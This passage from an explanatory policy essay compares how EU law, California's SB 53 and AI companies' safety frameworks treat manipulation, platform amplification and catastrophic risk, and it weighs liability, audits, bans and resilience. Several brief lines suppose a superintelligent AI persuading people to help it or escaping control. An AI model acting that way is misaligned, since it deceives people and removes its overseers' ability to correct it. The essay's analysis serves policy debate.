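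PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that the duty concerns how a service works, not whether a particular post should come down. A company has to consider whether its recommender algorithm, advertising and page design combine to spread harmful material widely. Under such a duty in Myanmar, Facebook would have had to ask whether its ranking was spreading hatred of the Rohingya, as well as whether it had enough moderators to delete the worst posts.

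A definition this broad is hard to enforce. Almost any bitter election has some negative effect on civic discourse, and the act sets no numerical threshold for when a company has done enough. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, examined the platforms' second round of risk assessments. Its criteria included whether outsiders could measure if a remedy worked, and whether a platform looked for risks in its own design or only in other people's misuse of it.

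On December 17, 2024, the month after Romania held a presidential election, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over election risks. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* uses the case to introduce its subject. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews the Romanian election and 2025 votes in Germany and Poland, and finds "a sobering picture" of the Digital Services Act's effectiveness, so officially recognizing a harm as systemic does not ensure that it is prevented.

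The EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Under the Act, such a risk has to come from abilities that only the most advanced models have. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. According to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

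The European code lists manipulation alongside nuclear weapons, while California leaves it out. The code defines manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. Because the distortion must be strategic, a party that uses a chatbot to deceive millions of voters fits the definition, but a chatbot that gives someone the wrong registration deadline by mistake doesn't. Signatories must also consider false content and threats to democratic processes when they look for further risks, though the code gives them more discretion over these.

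The code also comes closer than SB 53 to the accumulative pathway, because the features it associates with systemic risks include that they can set off chain reactions and cause damage that is hard to reverse. But the requirement about advanced abilities excludes an ordinary recommender algorithm, however much damage it does. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. They warned that the AI Act's computing threshold, 10^25 calculations, could soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the Commission to keep the focus on the most advanced.

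### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous abilities, along with cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and autonomy. It stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on "severe harm", which it sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks an ability closely only if the risk passes five tests. It concluded that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, without explaining which ones it failed. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest how the tests might come out:

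| Test | What it requires | Does a persuasive chatbot pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a path from the ability to severe harm | Perhaps, through vaccine refusal or riots |
| Measurable | Tests can track the ability | Yes, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people |
| Severe | The harm could reach the size given above | Doubtful for a single campaign |
| Net new | Nobody could do this with the tools of 2021 | Partly, since propaganda is old but a tireless debater for every voter is new |
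| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can repair it | Mostly not, since over half of the effect faded within a month |

The last test matters most for accumulated harm. A slow harm meets it only if no feasible remedy exists, and people who fear a gradual catastrophe find it hardest to prove that the harm would be permanent.

OpenAI's stated reason was that many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would continue to investigate influence operations, support state laws on labeling where AI content comes from, and forbid people from using its products to manipulate political views. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company appeared to be changing its approach and might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

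OpenAI left persuasion off both its main list of risks and its secondary list, which covers risks that need more research. That is defensible for ordinary political arguments, since shifting people's views on housing policy by ten points doesn't kill anyone. It is harder to defend for extinction risk, because a superintelligent system might persuade people to help it. Richards and colleagues, who think the extinction warnings are misguided, also wanted more work on manipulation, and few abilities worry both camps as much.

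Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, though the expected harm still has to be severe. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

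OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, in a different document. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the Californian and European rules. The framework covers four risks, including harmful manipulation such as election interference. OpenAI divides the other three into tiers according to what a model can do. It has no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and prefers to look for misuse after releasing a model.

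OpenAI (2026) announced on the same day that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In August the company applied the framework to a forthcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). European rules thus seem to have made OpenAI name manipulation as a serious risk, but they haven't yet led it to set a level of persuasiveness at which it would hold a model back.

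### Risks that are too well understood

The governments that attended the 2023 summit in Britain also commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. It contains no policy recommendations, but the subjects it covers influence what officials think AI safety is about.

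The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It therefore drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement other efforts that consider these broader concerns, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The 2026 edition still covers manipulation, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Based on evidence from before December 2025, it describes the use of AI for manipulation in the real world as documented but not yet widespread.

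They chose the narrower scope because they think policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is thinnest. That is a sensible way to choose research topics but a bad way to rank harms, because a harm can be left off the list when researchers have already shown that it is real. Anyone who reads the list as a ranking will then think that harm is less serious.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" in another sense, for the effects of spreading capable AI throughout the economy and society, such as job losses, or people losing the habit of thinking critically because they rely on chatbots. They note in a footnote that the AI Act uses the term differently. Of the three meanings, theirs is probably the closest to the concerns of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who was one of the writers.

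### A year of false stories before an election

Suppose that for a year before a national election in an EU country, a large platform's recommender algorithm amplifies false stories about rigged voting machines. Ordinary users write some of the stories, and a political group produces the rest with a leading company's chatbot. When the results come in, supporters of the losing side riot and 60 people die. The table shows which rules would apply, with each company's rules judged as if the group had used that company's chatbot.

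| Rule | The platform's amplification | The group's use of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No, since persuasion isn't a listed behavior |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, once the stories are on the platform |
| EU code of practice | No, unless the ranking relies on a model the code covers | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | No, though its usage policies forbid it |
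| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | No | Yes, but without a threshold |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Only if the model's abilities reach the threshold |

The 60 deaths don't change any of these answers. They exceed California's threshold, but the model did none of the three things on the list. The Digital Services Act would have applied even if nobody had been hurt.

Where the voters live matters much more. The Digital Services Act wouldn't protect American voters, and none of the other rules in the table covers an ordinary recommender algorithm, so Americans would need some other law to hold the platform responsible.

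Even European law leaves a gap, because this campaign used a chatbot and a feed together, and officials would examine them under separate laws. The chatbot's developer would assess whether its model can manipulate people, and the platform would assess its ranking. Each might find a modest risk, although a chatbot that writes persuasive falsehoods is more dangerous when a feed shows them to the readers most likely to share them. Kasirzadeh's proposal that regulators in different sectors pool their data would help here, even if her "perfect storm" never happens.

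### Remedies that serve both camps

People who disagree about extinction risk can still support many of the same rules. Legal liability is the usual example. In its newsletter after the 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety also cited the AI Now Institute's call for humans to be able to override an automated system's decisions. That power would let a detective reject a bad face match and an engineer stop an AI agent that was pursuing the wrong goal.

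Liability works less well at either end of the scale of harm. The son of the murdered Ethiopian professor has spent years trying to hold Meta responsible, and he still has to connect its algorithm to his father's death. At the other end, no company could pay for a disaster that killed a hundred million people, and if humans went extinct there would be no court to hear the case. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, liability gives it too little reason to avoid damage far greater than that.

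Laws can require audits and outside access before a disaster happens. Researchers can't say how far Facebook's ranking spread hatred in Myanmar, partly because Meta has the records, and evaluators such as METR can't investigate an AI company's break-ins without its cooperation. The Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the biggest platforms and lets approved researchers request data from them. SB 53 is weaker. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved, but apparently doesn't require them to use any.

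Whistleblowers have helped both causes too. Frances Haugen's leak exposed what Facebook knew about its feeds, and Jacob Coxon's resignation made the fears of AI researchers front-page news. The experts who led drafting of the European code asked for a dedicated channel for AI employees to report problems safely.

People disagree more sharply about open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how they work. Bengio and colleagues note that such models help researchers and companies with few resources. A group like Timnit Gebru's could adapt one to find threats in Tigrinya without asking a large company's permission. But developers can't recall a model after releasing it, and users can remove its safeguards. People have good reason to want more open-weight models if they mainly fear concentrated corporate power, and fewer if they fear that a terrorist will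 use one to design a pathogen.

The two kinds of risk also need checks at different times. A platform can undo a bad change to its feed within weeks, so monitoring after release may catch a lot of misinformation before it does lasting damage. Nobody could count on recalling a superintelligent system that had escaped, so the important tests have to come before release, or even before training finishes.

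### What to ban

The priorities differ most clearly in proposed bans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in a headline that it would criminalize today's AI. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

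That same month, Claims Journal reported, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. As evidence, it quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, warnings that critics have long complained are good advertising.

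Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators didn't need to estimate the chance of extinction to pass this ban. The apps harm identifiable people and have hardly any legitimate use, so Europeans lose almost nothing from the ban. They would lose much more from a halt to advanced AI, which would delay new medicines and other benefits. Whether a halt is worth that loss depends heavily on how likely extinction is, and on whether a halt in one country would stop developers elsewhere.

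Neither kind of ban would affect the recommender algorithm in the election example. Banning misinformation itself would require officials to decide which political statements are false, and the party in power would have a stake in those decisions. Rules about ranking and audits are safer because they apply regardless of which party a rumor favors.

According to The National Law Review, legislators added the European ban through an amendment that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include many that employers use to choose workers and that police use to identify suspects. The amendment protected victims of fake nudes sooner but delayed protection for people at risk of wrongful arrest. Present harms can therefore compete for lawmakers' attention with each other as well as with extinction.

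### Preparing society for failures

Some people would put less weight on stopping dangerous AI and more on helping society cope with it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organization. They expect advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and institutions change than on how quickly the technology improves. They favor many kinds of defense, of which alignment is only one, and argue that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

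Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues list stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions with the staff and skills to handle unfamiliar threats as ways to build it. In an election, one simple measure could be letting people register on the day they vote, so that they can still vote if a chatbot gives them the wrong deadline. Paper ballots would let officials recount the votes in public when a rumor spreads that the machines were rigged.

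This approach can reduce the risk from accumulating harms even if nobody knows how much each one contributes. In the earlier pandemic example, misinformation raised the chance of a failed response from 20% to 30%, and the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.3%. If better hospitals and health agencies halved the chance of failure to 15%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.15%. With these invented numbers, that is a bigger improvement than eliminating misinformation, and officials could make it without deciding whether any particular story was false.

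Resilience would help much less against the catastrophe Evan Hubinger fears, since a society can't recover if no one survives. Kapoor and colleagues' answer depends on their view that institutions slow AI's effects, which would give people time to notice trouble and respond. If AI systems improve themselves as fast as Hubinger expects, and can act without waiting for human institutions, better-prepared hospitals and election offices won't be enough.

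The approach can also leave companies with too little responsibility. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the problem needs solutions at the level of society, which sounds much like an argument for resilience. Society may well have to provide most of those solutions. But if election officials have to answer thousands of calls about a rumor, taxpayers pay for the staff while the platform that spread it keeps the advertising revenue. Gebru and colleagues would rather make the builders pay, and a liability law could make a platform cover at least part of the cost.
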